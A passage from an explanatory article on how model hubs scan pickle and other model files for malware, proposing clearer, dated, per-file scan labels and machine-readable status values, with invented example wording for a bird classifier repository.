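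The same survey found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered no other format. New models seem to use pickle much less (Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of recent repositories), but the older ones will remain in use for years. If PyTorch's restricted loader accepts an old file, the file's owner can use it to convert the weights to safetensors without running unapproved functions.

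### Clearer labels

Digregorio and colleagues recommend that hubs make scan results more transparent. A label could show which scanners ran, what they read and when, and what they could not read.

The wording below is an illustration, not a label that any hub uses. It describes an invented repository that contains the same bird classifier in two formats:

> **Model scanners could not read one of the two model files and found no known threats in the other.** No model scanner on this hub can read the format of `birds.skops`. ClamAV compared that file with known malware on 2 December 2026 and found no match, and VirusTotal has no record of it. ClamAV, the import scan, Guardian and JFrog read `birds.pkl` on the same day and found no known threats. These results apply only to version 7c1e9a2. The scans did not test how the model behaves or confirm who published it.

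The unread file comes first because many people will read only the top line. Users can tell from the date whether the scan predates a newly reported attack, and from the version number that the publisher may have changed the files since the scan.

Warnings need more detail too. Qin and colleagues complain that PickleScan and ModelScan report a "dangerous import" without showing how the file uses it, while Fickling can bury the important part among routine operations. For `birds.pt`, which had one harmless use of `getattr`, a hub could replace "Unsafe" with a warning like this, which is also an illustration:

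> **This file needs review because it uses `getattr`.** The import scan flags this function because attackers can use it to reach dangerous ones. JFrog examined this use on 2 December 2026 and found that it looks up one of the model's own functions.

A hub can write the second sentence only if one of its scanners examines how a file uses its functions.

Software that downloads models needs the same distinctions in machine-readable form. A hub could publish a fixed set of values, such as `no_known_threats`, `not_examined`, `pending` and `flagged`, and report one for each file and scanner. A company could then block Skops files that a scanner has not examined without blocking every pickle file that uses `getattr`.
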